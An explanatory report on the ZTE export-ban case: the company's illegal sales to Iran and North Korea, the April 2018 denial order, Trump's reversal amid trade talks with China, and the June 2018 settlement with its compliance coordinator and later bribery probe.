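# Trump's Reversal on ZTE and the June 2018 Settlement

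## What had ZTE done, and why did the April 2018 ban stop its business?

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephone networks and smartphones, from buying American parts and software for seven years. ZTE had broken a settlement it had signed a year earlier over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Within a month of the ban the company had stopped most of its operations. President Donald Trump then intervened during trade talks with China, and in June the department replaced the ban with a new settlement. Critics charged that the administration had traded law enforcement for diplomacy. The merit of that charge depends first on how serious ZTE's offences were and what the ban did to the company.

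ZTE, short for Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation, is based in Shenzhen in southern China. In 2018 it had about 80,000 staff and was the world's fourth-largest telecoms equipment supplier, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s 5G expansion plans threatened as ZTE is pinched*. Along with its larger rival Huawei, it was a main supplier to all three of China's national carriers. TelecomLead's *ZTE faces more pressure in US* put its 2017 revenue at 108.82 billion yuan, roughly $17 billion at the time. Americans who had heard of ZTE knew it for its cheap phones, and it ranked fourth in US smartphone sales.

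### What a denial order does

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls on commercial and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations, apply to goods regardless of who holds them. According to *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018), a client memo from the law firm Covington, the rules cover anything leaving the United States and anything of US origin, wherever it is. They also cover a foreign-made product if its share of controlled American content exceeds a small set limit, and in some cases a product that contains no American parts but comes directly from sensitive American technology. So a router that a Chinese company assembles around American chips can remain under American rules when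 the company sells it, and sending it to Iran without a US licence can be an offence even if the router was never in the United States.

In March 2016, BIS put ZTE on the Entity List, a milder restriction than the April 2018 ban. Anyone supplying a listed company with items covered by the regulations needs a licence from BIS. Sixteen days after listing ZTE, BIS issued a temporary general licence that let nearly all the trade resume.

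A denial order is much stricter. The company it names may not apply for or use a licence. It may not order, buy, receive, store, finance or service American exports that fall under the regulations, or benefit from them in any way. The order also bars everyone else, American or foreign, from sending ZTE an item under the regulations, helping it get one, or repairing American equipment it already owns. Covington's lawyers pointed out that a supplier could not service a wholly non-American machine at ZTE if the job required an American tool or program. Violators faced civil fines of $295,141 or twice the value of the deal, whichever was higher, and up to 20 years in prison in criminal cases.

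The ban covered even common off-the-shelf components and commercial software, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018). Trade that involved no item under US jurisdiction stayed legal. The order also named only ZTE and its subsidiary ZTE Kangxun, so other affiliates could keep buying such items if they did not act for those two or pass the goods to them.

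### The sales to Iran and North Korea

The conduct that led to ZTE's first settlement began no later than January 2010. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described this conduct in a charging letter attached to its *Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation and ZTE Kangxun Telecommunications Ltd* of March 23, 2017, and ZTE admitted every allegation in the letter. In late 2010, ZTE signed contracts to build networks for two Iranian operators. One was the Telecommunications Company of Iran, whose majority owner was a consortium that the Revolutionary Guard Corps owned or controlled. Its contract with ZTE included a surveillance function.

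American goods made up only a small part of the value of ZTE's contracts with Iranian buyers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million* reports about $32 million of US-origin items, against contracts worth hundreds of millions. But the buyers would not have signed without the American routers, processors, servers and databases, so BIS called them the "lynchpin" of the scheme.

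ZTE knew the law and planned ways around it. Staff wrote "YL" for Iran in internal papers, set up a front company called Beijing 8 Star, and packed American items between foreign ones in case customs officers opened a container. In September 2011 the chief executive and three other senior managers signed a legal department report on the risks of these practices, including that the US government might put ZTE on a "Blacklist" and ban it from buying US products. They went ahead, and the report named more than 70 employees to committees that would manage the risk.

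Reuters exposed some of the Iranian business in March 2012, BIS served a subpoena on ZTE's American affiliate, and ZTE suspended its shipments that May. In November 2013, management decided to resume them, against the view of its in-house lawyers. Shipments restarted by July 2014 through another Chinese company, with "Qatar" as the new code word for Iran. Meanwhile, ZTE had its outside lawyers, who did not know the claim was false, assure American investigators that the trade had ended in 2012. In January 2016, ZTE's worried leaders set up a team of 13 people to remove the later Iranian sales from the company's databases, then gave the altered version to forensic accountants hired by the outside lawyers. The team's emails were deleted automatically every night, and any member who disclosed the work would owe ZTE a million yuan, about $150,000.

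On 283 occasions between 2010 and 2015, ZTE also handed over equipment containing American parts to people acting for a North Korean state telecoms company, knowing that they would drive it across the border. These shipments account for most of the 380 violations that ZTE admitted. The Iranian conspiracy counts as one, and the other 96 are acts of evasion, in which ZTE lied to investigators or hid or destroyed evidence.

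In March 2017 ZTE settled with three U.S. departments. The parent company agreed to plead guilty in a federal court in Texas to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and making a material false statement, and to accept three years' probation under a court-appointed monitor. Payments under the settlements totaled $892,360,064.

| Recipient | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | $430,488,798 | Guilty plea: a fine of $286,992,532 and a forfeiture of $143,496,266 |
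| BIS | $361,000,000 | 380 violations of the Export Administration Regulations |
| Treasury Department | $100,871,266 | 251 apparent violations of the Iran sanctions |
| **Total payable** | **$892,360,064** | |
| BIS, suspended | $300,000,000 | Payable only if ZTE broke the settlement |

The Treasury's share of the penalty was 95 percent of the legal maximum. The department's sanctions office, OFAC, called the case "egregious" in its *Enforcement Information for March 7, 2017* (2017) and noted that ZTE had not voluntarily reported its violations.

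BIS suspended two further penalties for seven years: the last $300 million of its fine and a seven-year denial order. They would stay suspended only if ZTE paid on time, submitted six audit reports, committed no new export violation and truthfully disclosed any facts BIS requested. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross warned in remarks published with the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty* (2017), "If they step out of line, those penalties will be immediately imposed."

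### The letters about discipline

ZTE had already broken the rules. On November 30, 2016, while it was still negotiating, its lawyers wrote to the US government about disciplinary measures it had taken or would soon take against staff involved in the violations. The measures listed included letters of reprimand and cuts of 30 to 50 percent in 2016 bonuses. On July 20, 2017, four months into its probation, ZTE wrote again to say that it had carried out the measures against nine named employees. American agents had asked to interview nearly all of the nine during the investigation, and three had served on the team that purged the databases.

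Between them the two letters covered 39 people. Commerce officials told Reuters, as the South China Morning Post related, that ZTE had promised to dismiss four senior employees and to reprimand 35 others or reduce their bonuses. BIS made no complaint about the four dismissals. Its complaint was about the rest, and the text of its order in the Federal Register (2018) gives the sequence of events:

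- On February 2, 2018, BIS asked for a status report on everyone in the two letters, with their pay and bonuses since March 2017.
- On March 6 ZTE's lawyers admitted in a conference call that the letters contained false statements. ZTE had sent no reprimands, and all but one of the employees concerned had received their 2016 bonus. The reprimands finally went out that month.
- On March 13 BIS gave notice that it proposed to activate the suspended penalties. ZTE replied three days later.
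- On April 15 Richard Majauskas, the acting assistant secretary for export enforcement, activated the denial order in full, to run until March 13, 2025.

ZTE had argued in its reply that a deliberate lie would have made no sense, because it would have meant risking $300 million and a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" to avoid sending some letters and cutting some bonuses. It asked BIS to wait for an internal investigation. Majauskas answered that ZTE's reasons were irrelevant, since no findings could make the statements true, and that the company had taken reckless risks before. The 2011 report supports this last point, as ZTE's leaders had put the danger of a ban in writing and carried on anyway. Majauskas also explained why BIS did not simply collect the $300 million. Paying $892 million had not made ZTE truthful, so paying about a third as much again was unlikely to.

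"Instead of reprimanding ZTE staff and senior management, ZTE rewarded them," Ross said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018). The announcement also described the ban as a regulatory action "unrelated to any ongoing trade-related actions".

ZTE (2018) called the decision unfair and "unacceptable" in a statement on April 20, and threatened to go to court. It said that it had found the problem itself, reported it immediately, and acted against those responsible. It had also hired an American law firm to investigate, and complained that BIS had not waited for the firm's work. It said that since 2016 it had trained over 65,000 employees, given the monitor 132,000 pages of documents, and spent more than $50 million on export compliance in 2017 alone.

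ZTE's claim to have reported itself is weak. It confessed 32 days after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had demanded the pay records that would have exposed it, and about 15 months after the first letter. In June it admitted the findings of the April order in the BIS *Superseding Settlement Agreement*. Its complaint that the ban was disproportionate is stronger. The new offence involved no shipments. The 2017 settlement allowed BIS to activate a denial order of *up to* seven years, and Majauskas gave a reason for rejecting a fine but none for rejecting a shorter ban. However, BIS polices a company like ZTE largely through what the company tells it, and false assurances about the people who had run the cover-up directly undermine that oversight.

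### Why the ban was close to fatal

ZTE could not finish its products without US-made components, even though they made up at most 15 percent of its spending on materials, according to an estimate from the bank Nomura quoted by the South China Morning Post. ZTE's Iranian customers likewise could not have had their networks without American routers.

Some of the parts had no other source. Andrew Schmitt, an optical industry analyst, wrote in Lightwave's *What's next for ZTE, and optical suppliers, after ban?* (2018) that the Commerce Department had "effectively signed a death warrant for ZTE". He named two of these parts: tunable lasers, and the switching modules that steer separate wavelengths of light through a fibre network. He saw the same problem with control processors, software, Qualcomm's phone chips and FPGAs, which are chips that an equipment maker can reprogram after buying them.

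Other parts had non-American suppliers, but ZTE might not have been able to buy from them. Japanese and Chinese firms made high-speed optical modules, but another analyst, Vladimir Kozlov of the research firm LightCounting, wrote that many if not all of these firms used American components, so the ban might cover their modules too. A Huawei subsidiary made some of the signal-processing chips ZTE needed, but it had little reason to help its parent's competitor. For its phones, ZTE could keep using the open-source Android system, but it was unclear whether Google could continue to license its own apps to ZTE.

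Some of ZTE's suppliers also depended on it. The optical supplier Acacia Communications had earned just under a third of its 2017 revenue from ZTE, and its shares fell 35 percent on news of the ban, according to the Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. ban on sales to China's ZTE opens*. Shares of Oclaro, which got 18 percent of its revenue from ZTE, fell 14 percent.

ZTE kept its main operations going for only about three weeks after the ban. It halted trading in its shares, and on May 6 it disclosed in ZTE's *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) that it had asked BIS for a stay of the order. On May 9, it reported in another *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) that "the major operating activities of the Company have ceased." ZTE added that it still had sufficient cash, so it was not yet insolvent. But it had run out of parts, and a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times (2018) said it had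 no way to replenish its inventory. All three main divisions had almost stopped selling, ZTE had closed its online shops, and carriers such as Australia's Telstra had dropped its phones. An email to senior employees called the next two weeks a "critical window" and told managers to calm their staff.

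## Why did Trump reverse the ban, and how was it tied to the trade talks?

Before ZTE announced on May 9, 2018 that its main operations had ceased, Chinese officials had raised the ban with American trade negotiators, and President Xi Jinping had raised it with Trump. On May 13, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to help the company. Over the next month, he and his officials gave several reasons for the order that are hard to reconcile.

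### The tariff dispute and the Beijing talks

The ban came during a growing fight over tariffs. In early April, China had announced tariffs on American farm goods, including pork and ginseng, in response to Trump's tariffs on steel and aluminium. Trump was also threatening tariffs on up to $150 billion of Chinese goods over alleged intellectual property violations, and Beijing had promised to respond in kind. On April 18, three days after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) signed the ZTE order, China set a preliminary duty of 178.6 percent on American sorghum, which all but ended that trade, according to Farm Policy News' *Trade Update* (2018). China had opened the sorghum investigation in February, so the ban did not prompt it.

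The two governments met in Beijing on May 3 and 4, with Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin leading the American side and Vice Premier Liu He, Xi's chief economic adviser, the Chinese. The Americans reportedly demanded a $200 billion cut in China's trade surplus by 2020, much lower tariffs, and fewer subsidies for advanced technology (Stanton and Zhao 2018, *SinoTech*). China wanted Trump to call off the planned tariffs and to treat Chinese investors more fairly in national security reviews.

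China also wanted relief for ZTE. A spokesperson for its commerce ministry said publicly that China had made "stern representations" about the company and that the Americans had promised to report them to Trump (CGTN, *China lodges representations on ZTE in trade talks with US*). Two anonymous sources told Reuters that China had asked Washington to hear ZTE's appeal and amend the ban (Zhang, Martina and Lee, 2018, *China offers to increase U.S. imports, cut tariffs on some products*). Other anonymous sources said that Chinese officials had threatened to halt the wider trade talks unless Washington eased the sanctions (Martina, 2018, *China, U.S. near deal on ZTE reprieve; Beijing cuts auto tariffs*). The following week, there were reports that Liu might cancel his return visit to Washington.

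### The call of May 8

Trump and Xi spoke by phone on the morning of May 8. Trump had tweeted beforehand that the main topics would be trade and North Korea, as The China Project's *Trump phones his ‘friend’ Xi Jinping* noted. The White House readout covers both topics but does not mention ZTE.

John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, gave a fuller version two years later in his memoir, *The Room Where It Happened*. In the passage, which Zheng quotes in *John Bolton book reveals ‘Xi Jinping’s personal appeals to Donald Trump’*, Xi brought up the restrictions on ZTE, which Trump called "very strong, even harsh". Trump said he had told Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross to work something out for China. Xi replied that he would owe Trump a favour if this happened, and Trump immediately answered that he was doing it because of Xi.

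Bolton wrote the book as a harsh critic of Trump, so he is not a neutral witness, and the administration sued to stop it. Robert Lighthizer, the US trade representative, flatly denied another passage, in which Trump asks Xi for help with his re-election (Cathey, 2020, *Bolton, in new book, alleges Trump asked China to help him*). But Trump himself confirmed the core of the ZTE story within days of the call. "He asked me to do it, and I would do that," he told reporters on May 17 (White House transcript). Mnuchin also said on television that Xi had made the request (The Hill, *Mnuchin*). The claim that a favour was promised in return comes from Bolton alone.

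If Bolton has the order of the conversation right, Trump had instructed Ross before Xi offered anything, and Xi then offered only to return the favor, without either man specifying how.

### The tweets

In *Tweets of May 13, 2018*, Trump (2018) announced that he and Xi were working together to get ZTE "back into business". He explained that there were "Too many jobs in China lost" and said the Commerce Department had its instructions. The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, quoted by WBUR (2018), said the tweet surprised many in Trump's inner circle and that government departments had not discussed it beforehand. They named Mnuchin as the key figure in the ZTE discussions, though Ross's Commerce Department had issued the ban.

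On Monday Ross told reporters that his department would look at "alternative remedies", and that "our position has been that's an enforcement action separate from trade." Trump undercut him within hours, the trade journal AJOT reported, by tweeting that ZTE bought a large share of its parts from American companies and that the case also reflected "the larger trade deal" under negotiation with China and his own relationship with Xi. According to Associated Press' *Trump offers U.S. aid to penalized Chinese telecom company* (2018), White House spokesman Raj Shah described the review as part of a "give and take" with China but said it would be consistent with the law.

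Trump had given four reasons for reversing the ban in two days. The Los Angeles Times interpreted the second day's tweet as a response to critics in both parties, who had focused on the line about Chinese jobs.

In *Tweets of May 16, 2018* (2018), Trump denied that he had backed down. He wrote that nothing had happened with ZTE "except as it pertains to the larger trade deal", that he had not yet seen China's demands, and that the meetings had not started. The last two claims were true only of the Washington round of talks, which was due to begin the next day. China had presented its demands, including one about ZTE, in Beijing two weeks earlier.

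On May 22, sitting beside the South Korean president, Trump told reporters that there was no deal yet but that he envisaged new management, a new board, strict security rules and a fine that "could be a billion-three", according to the White House transcript. He said he was looking at the case "as a favor to the President", meaning Xi. On May 25 he announced the outcome in a tweet, reproduced in The Register's *Trump’s new ZTE tweet trumps old ZTE tweets* (2018). He said he had closed ZTE down and then let it reopen in return for security guarantees, a change of management and board, purchases of American parts and a $1.3 billion fine. The requirement to buy American parts cannot have been a burden to ZTE, which had shut down because it couldn't get them.

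### What China was said to offer

Two days after the first tweet, the Wall Street Journal reported that the governments were close to a deal in which the United States would give ZTE a reprieve and China would hold back the tariffs on American farm goods that it had announced in April. Those tariffs covered about $3 billion of exports, according to Palmer (2018) in *Mnuchin*. China would also ease some non-tariff barriers, such as the stricter quality tests that had been holding up American soybeans in Chinese ports. The Journal's sources, people in both countries whom officials had briefed, warned that the deal could still collapse.

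China's second reported concession concerned Qualcomm, the San Diego company that made chips for ZTE's phones. Qualcomm wanted to buy NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, and needed approval from China's competition authorities. According to the Los Angeles Times, Chinese officials had held up the application in response to the ZTE penalties. On May 14, the day after Trump's first tweet, China's commerce ministry restarted the review.

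Beijing publicly welcomed Trump's help but did not acknowledge a quid pro quo. Its foreign ministry said it was in close touch with Washington over the details. On May 17, commerce ministry spokesman Gao Feng said China would "not make any deal at the cost of China's core interests", Yicai Global reported. Gao also urged the United States to act on ZTE as soon as possible, according to *China does not want to see escalation in Sino-U.S. trade tension* (Chen, 2018).

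Liu did come to Washington, and the talks of May 17 and 18 ended in a joint White House statement about "effective measures to substantially reduce" the American trade deficit with China. The Americans had failed to get a specific figure, as Inquirer Business' *US, China agree to cut American trade deficit* (2018) pointed out, and the statement did not mention ZTE, as myRepublica noted. But one anonymous source told Reuters that Mnuchin and Liu had also made a "handshake deal" to drop the ban in exchange for larger Chinese purchases of farm products. A second source said that China might remove its retaliatory farm tariffs too.

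Mnuchin told CNBC on May 21 that "there was no quid pro quo" and called ZTE "a completely separate issue", and he repeated the denial to a Senate panel the next day, according to CBS News' *Mnuchin says no quid pro quo in ZTE rescue talks*. His denial of a specific swap may be accurate, because the only evidence against it comes from anonymous sources. But he also denied any connection between ZTE and the trade talks, and Trump had asserted one in writing on May 14 and again on May 16. On May 17 Trump told reporters that anything done for ZTE was "just a small component of the overall deal". Trump's repeated statements, which did him no political good, are better evidence of a connection than Mnuchin's denial is against one.

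### What Washington received

In his memoir, Bolton asked, "And what did we receive in exchange?" and answered, "Good question." By the end of July 2018, most of the reported concessions had failed to materialize.

| Chinese step or offer | Evidence of a tie to ZTE | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the April tariffs on about $3 billion of goods | Anonymous sources | China kept them, and on July 6 added 25 percent to soybeans, pork and many other farm goods |
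| Lifting the sorghum duty | Timing; China had discussed the case in the Beijing talks | China dropped the duty on May 18, during Liu's visit, but put a 25 percent tariff on sorghum on July 6 |
| Approving Qualcomm's purchase of NXP | Press reports that China had stalled the review over ZTE | China restarted the review on May 14 but never approved the deal; Qualcomm gave up on July 26 |
| Cutting the tariff on imported cars from 25 to 15 percent | Timing only | The cut took effect on July 1 for all countries; from July 6 American-built cars faced 40 percent |
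| Buying more American farm and energy products | Anonymous sources | China made a larger offer in June, on condition that Trump imposed no tariffs |

The car tariff cut is the least likely of China's concessions to have been made in return for relief for ZTE. China had promised in April to open its car market and had offered lower car tariffs by May 4, before Trump reversed course on ZTE. Both German and American carmakers stood to gain from the cut.

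The purchases were potentially worth far more. In late May, Bloomberg's *China’s ZTE to Pay $1.3 Billion Fine to Re-Open, Trump Says* (2018) described China's commitments as "vague". After Ross visited Beijing in early June, the Wall Street Journal reported that Liu had offered to buy almost $70 billion of American goods, including soybeans, natural gas and coal. The offer would lapse if Trump imposed tariffs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China ‘offered to buy US$70 billion in American products to remove tariffs’*.

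The two sides had suspended their tariff plans over the weekend of the joint statement, but on May 29 the White House announced that it would go ahead with its tariffs. In mid-June Trump confirmed tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods and then threatened more. The Dow fell by more than 300 points on June 19, as WBUR's *Dow Falls Amid New Tariff Threats* (2018) reported. The first American tariffs, on $34 billion of imports, took effect on July 6, and China matched them the same day. Commerce lifted the ZTE ban on July 13, even though the trade deal to which Trump had tied ZTE's relief had already broken down.

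If the purchases were China's side of an exchange, they came with a condition that Trump chose not to meet, so this record does not prove that China broke a deal. Easing the ban may still have gained something, since Liu might otherwise have stayed in China and the May truce, which lasted about ten days, might never have happened.

### Which explanation fits best

Mnuchin defended the reversal by saying the penalty had gone too far. "The objective was not to put ZTE out of business," he told the senators. Some outside observers shared the concern. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, disliked how Trump reversed the ban but thought the ban itself "may have been going overboard". However, this concern does not easily explain why Trump acted, because BIS had imposed the ban despite ZTE's warning that it would be fatal, so the department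 had every reason to expect the collapse. ZTE's request for a stay also gave BIS an ordinary way to reconsider the ban without an order from the president.

The ban did hurt American suppliers. Reuters put the American share of ZTE's components at 25 to 30 percent, and the Associated Press cited figures from the research firm IDC of more than 40 percent, both well above Nomura's figure of at most 15 percent. When trading opened on the Monday after Trump's first tweet, shares of Acacia Communications jumped 11 percent and those of Oclaro 6.8 percent. Trump said on May 22 that he had heard from the suppliers. But investors had seen the damage on the day of the ban, four weeks before he acted, and he brought up American companies only after his first explanation had met with ridicule and anger. Concern for suppliers probably made the reversal easier to defend and may have influenced its terms,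 but it does not explain the timing.

Xi's request explains the reversal. The ban had stood for three weeks when Xi raised it, and Trump's public order followed five days later. Trump called it a favour, and so did his trade adviser Peter Navarro, who told Fox News on June 10 that Trump "did this as a personal favor to the president of China", as Price reported for Reuters. Navarro, a hard-liner on China, had missed the Washington talks after reportedly quarrelling with Mnuchin in Beijing, so he may have wanted to distance himself from the decision. But he was defending it on television, and his account matches Trump's. Bolton later wrote that Trump saw the case as "an opportunity to make personal gestures" to Xi, according to Capacity Media's *Re-election in 2020 shaped Trump’s response to Huawei and ZTE*.

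Navarro described Trump's favour to Xi as goodwill "for bigger efforts", as quoted in FreightWaves' *White House sending mixed messages on ZTE deal*. *Senate Moves to Block Trump's Settlement With China's ZTE* (Detrick, 2018) linked the goodwill to Trump's June 12 summit with the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. China is North Korea's main backer. Xi had met Kim on the day of the May 8 call, and Trump complained twice that month that Kim's attitude had changed after that meeting. "When I'm dealing on trade, I have many other things in mind also," Trump said on May 22, then talked about China's control of its border with North Korea. He did not say that he had eased the ban to get China's help with North Korea, but he was plainly considering trade and North Korea together.

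Trump seems to have reversed the ban mostly because China had made ZTE an obstacle to the trade talks. His tweets suggest that he was using the ban as leverage for Chinese concessions, but that explanation fits the evidence less well. He publicly promised relief two days before Liu's delegation arrived, when he had nothing firm in return. The ban remained in force during the May talks, so he could still have held out for concessions. But the June settlement committed Washington to lifting the ban once ZTE had met certain conditions, none of which depended on Chinese trade policy.

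Some critics suspected a private motive. Shortly before the reversal, AFP reported that a Chinese state enterprise was putting hundreds of millions of dollars into an Indonesian property development linked to Trump's business, as Space War recalled. One member of Congress argued that Trump's dealings over ZTE broke the constitutional ban on gifts from foreign governments. AFP's report supports a connection in timing but does not establish that the money affected the decision, whereas Trump himself confirmed Xi's request.

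## What did the June 2018 settlement require, and has it held?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and ZTE signed a new settlement on June 7, 2018. It took effect the next day and began a ten-year probation that ends in June 2028. ZTE had to pay a record penalty, dismiss its leaders and accept an overseer chosen by BIS. In return, BIS agreed to lift the ban but kept the power to impose a longer one if ZTE broke the terms. By August 2026, BIS had not used that power, although a foreign-bribery investigation had given it a possible reason to.

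### The penalty

The settlement with the Bureau of Industry and Security set a civil penalty of $1.761 billion. ZTE had already paid $361 million of this in May 2017. It had 60 days to pay another $1 billion and 90 days to put the last $400 million into escrow at an American bank.

Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross gave a larger total of $2.29 billion in the announcement reprinted in AJOT's *ZTE Board, Management Changes and Strictest BIS Compliance Requirements Ever*. His figure also includes what ZTE paid the Justice and Treasury departments in 2017.

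| Payment | In the BIS penalty | In Ross's total |
|---|---|---|
| To BIS, 2017 | $361,000,000 | $361,000,000 |
| To BIS, 2018 | $1,000,000,000 | $1,000,000,000 |
| Into escrow, 2018 | $400,000,000 | $400,000,000 |
| To the Justice Department, 2017 | – | $430,488,798 |
| To the Treasury Department, 2017 | – | $100,871,266 |
| **Total** | **$1,761,000,000** | **$2,292,360,064** |

Both totals include the escrow money, which ZTE will get back if it complies until June 2028. It would then have paid about $1.89 billion under the 2017 and 2018 settlements, including $1 billion under the 2018 settlement.

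The $400 million escrow gives BIS a stronger hold on ZTE. When BIS suspended $300 million of ZTE's penalty in 2017, it had only ZTE's promise to pay. Now the bank must hand over the escrowed money as soon as it receives an order from BIS. BIS can also take just part of the money, so it can punish a small breach without destroying the company.

### New leaders and closer inspection

ZTE had 30 days to replace the entire boards of the parent company and its subsidiary ZTE Kangxun, and to dismiss everyone ranked senior vice president or above, along with any other executive responsible for the illegal exports or the false letters. No ZTE company may rehire them, though BIS could grant exemptions. Each new board also had to form a compliance committee of at least three independent directors.

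These dismissals went far beyond the four that ZTE had promised in the first settlement. But the June 2018 settlement did not specify who would choose the new leaders, as Radical Compliance's *FAQs on ZTE's Compliance Settlement* (2018) pointed out. ZTE also had 90 days to tell BIS about all Chinese government ownership and control of the company, but it did not have to reduce either. According to ZTE's *2026 Interim Results Announcement* (2026), two of its nine directors also held posts in China's state-owned aerospace industry.

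Several other terms made it harder for ZTE to hide illegal exports again:

- **Records.** ZTE must keep its export records in the United States or make them fully accessible from there. In 2016 its staff had purged databases in China.
- **Audits.** ZTE must submit nine audits of its export compliance, up from six under the 2017 settlement. The first three are reports from the court-appointed monitor, including one that BIS had received in January 2018. The coordinator carries out the other six after the monitor's term ends. ZTE's chief executive and chief legal officer must certify, under penalty of perjury, that to the best of their knowledge the company is complying.
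- **End-use checks.** American officials may check what happened to goods that ZTE received under US export rules, including goods in China. Such checks in China are normally subject to an understanding between the two countries' commerce ministries. The settlement exempts ZTE's transactions after March 2, 2017 from it.
- **Product lists.** ZTE had 180 days to publish the US export classification of everything it sells that falls under the American rules. Its customers can use the list to work out when they need a licence.

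The Chinese government can still limit what BIS learns. It did not sign the settlement, so it made no promise to let American inspectors in. ZTE may also withhold documents that it says contain Chinese state secrets, but it must tell BIS how many there are, describe each one and confirm that it has asked Beijing for permission to release them. Beijing did not object when ZTE handed over contracts, invoices and emails during the original investigation, but the settlement does not guarantee that it will allow future disclosures.

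The suspended ban covers the same transactions as the April 2018 ban but would last ten years instead of seven. The ten years would start on the day BIS determined that ZTE had broken the settlement, so a breach found in 2027 could lead to a ban until 2037. ZTE kept its right under the export regulations to be notified and to respond, but it gave up any administrative appeal.

### The special compliance coordinator

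The Commerce Department said the compliance measures were the strictest BIS had ever imposed. The main one was a special compliance coordinator, whom BIS selects and ZTE pays for the full ten years. The coordinator checks whether ZTE and its affiliates worldwide obey US export controls and the settlement. Fox, a lawyer, wrote in Compliance Week that the new office was in effect the Commerce Department's own monitor at ZTE, separate from the court-appointed one.

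ZTE must give the coordinator full access to the staff, records, computer systems and facilities relevant to export compliance. It must also pay for the coordinator's assistants, of whom BIS and ZTE expected at least six. If the coordinator finds credible evidence that ZTE has failed to report an illegal transaction, the coordinator must tell BIS promptly. Otherwise, the coordinator reports at least every three months in the first year and at least twice a year after that. The Commerce Department promised monitoring "on a real-time basis". The coordinator has enough access to attempt this, but the settlement requires only these reports.

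The coordinator reports "equally" to BIS and to ZTE's chief executive and board. "A servant cannot have two masters," Radical Compliance objected. In practice BIS has much more control over the post than ZTE does:

- ZTE cannot dismiss the coordinator. It can only give its reasons to BIS, which makes the decision.
- BIS has the final word if ZTE complains that a request is too burdensome.
- ZTE may not hire the coordinator or the coordinator's staff for five years after the BIS order ends, so they cannot earn a job there by being lenient.
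- If ZTE fails to pay or cooperate, BIS may treat that as a breach of the settlement.

Radical Compliance also asked what would happen if the coordinator reported new misconduct and Trump bargained away any penalty, as he had just done with the ban. This objection is more serious because the settlement protects the coordinator from ZTE by giving power to BIS, which answers to the president.

The coordinator's authority is also narrow. It covers export controls, and Radical Compliance noted that the settlement did not mention the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials. It was unclear whether the coordinator would write compliance policies or investigate tips from staff. The settlement assigns the coordinator to monitor and report, but grants no express power to stop a shipment.

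### Trump's description of the deal

Trump's May 25 tweet, two weeks before the signing, was only partly accurate. The settlement does replace ZTE's leadership, and the new penalty of $1 billion, plus $400 million that ZTE may get back, is close to the fine he announced.

Trump's claims about American parts and security guarantees do not match the settlement's text. No clause requires ZTE to buy anything from American companies or guarantees that its phones and network equipment are safe from spying or sabotage. Ross said the settlement would let his department "protect U.S. national security", but its terms do this by controlling where ZTE sends American technology and do not address the risks of using ZTE's products in the United States.

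ZTE could in theory have made such promises separately. But the settlement rules out using any outside understanding to change its terms, so BIS could not treat a broken promise to buy American chips as a breach.

### The end of the ban

The ban stayed in force for five weeks after the signing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned companies that even after the ban ended, it could punish violations committed during those weeks, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Commerce Department Signs New Agreement with ZTE Lifting Denial Order* (2018). ZTE paid the $1 billion in June and put the $400 million in escrow in July. On July 13, Richard Majauskas, the official who had imposed the ban, ended it with BIS's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018). By then ZTE had replaced both boards and its senior leadership, the Commerce Department said.

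ZTE's business recovered, with revenue of 78 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, compared with about 109 billion in all of 2017. But it still depended on American suppliers, so a new ban could do it great harm. In late 2025 its high-end phones ran on Qualcomm chips, and it was buying from Intel and AMD for its phones, servers and network equipment.

In August 2026 ZTE reported that the $400 million was still in escrow, the new ban was still suspended, and it was still working with the coordinator on audits. It also said it had obeyed all applicable export controls in the first half of the year. In ZTE's *首席出口管制合规官致业务合作伙伴的季度通讯稿* (2026), a newsletter for business partners, its chief export compliance officer reported selling the company's compliance software to other Chinese firms, including the sportswear maker Anta.

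ZTE's assurances are weak evidence that it has complied, because BIS imposed the 2018 ban to punish it for false assurances. BIS had left the penalties suspended for eight years while it received audits and the coordinator's reports, which is stronger evidence. But the settlement does not require anyone to publish those documents, so outsiders cannot tell whether BIS found no breaches or found some and did not punish them.

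### The bribery investigation

The most serious known threat to the settlement is a bribery investigation rather than an export-control case. *Exclusive-China's ZTE may pay over $1 billion to the US* (Freifeld and Lynch, 2025), published by Reuters on December 10, 2025, reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether ZTE had paid bribes to win telecoms contracts in South America and elsewhere. Two anonymous sources said officials were working on a resolution that could cost ZTE more than $1 billion, and one said it could reach $2 billion or more. One source also said the Commerce Department was reviewing the same facts to see whether ZTE had broken the 2018 settlement. Commerce would neither confirm nor deny this.

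ZTE had been suspected of bribery since at least 2015, when the ethics council of Norway's government pension fund recommended excluding the company over corruption allegations in 18 countries. The American case moved forward while Washington was cutting back on such prosecutions. In February 2025 Trump had ordered a 180-day pause in foreign-bribery enforcement, according to the law firm Paul Weiss, and the Justice Department then prioritized cases that affected American economic and security interests. A case against a Chinese telecoms company fits those priorities.

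A bribe would not automatically break the 2018 settlement, but one paid during ZTE's three years of court probation could. ZTE's probation under the settlement forbids new export violations, and paying a bribe is not in itself one. But it also requires ZTE to comply with its 2017 plea agreement and criminal sentence. That sentence included the court probation, and federal law forbids a defendant on probation to commit another crime.

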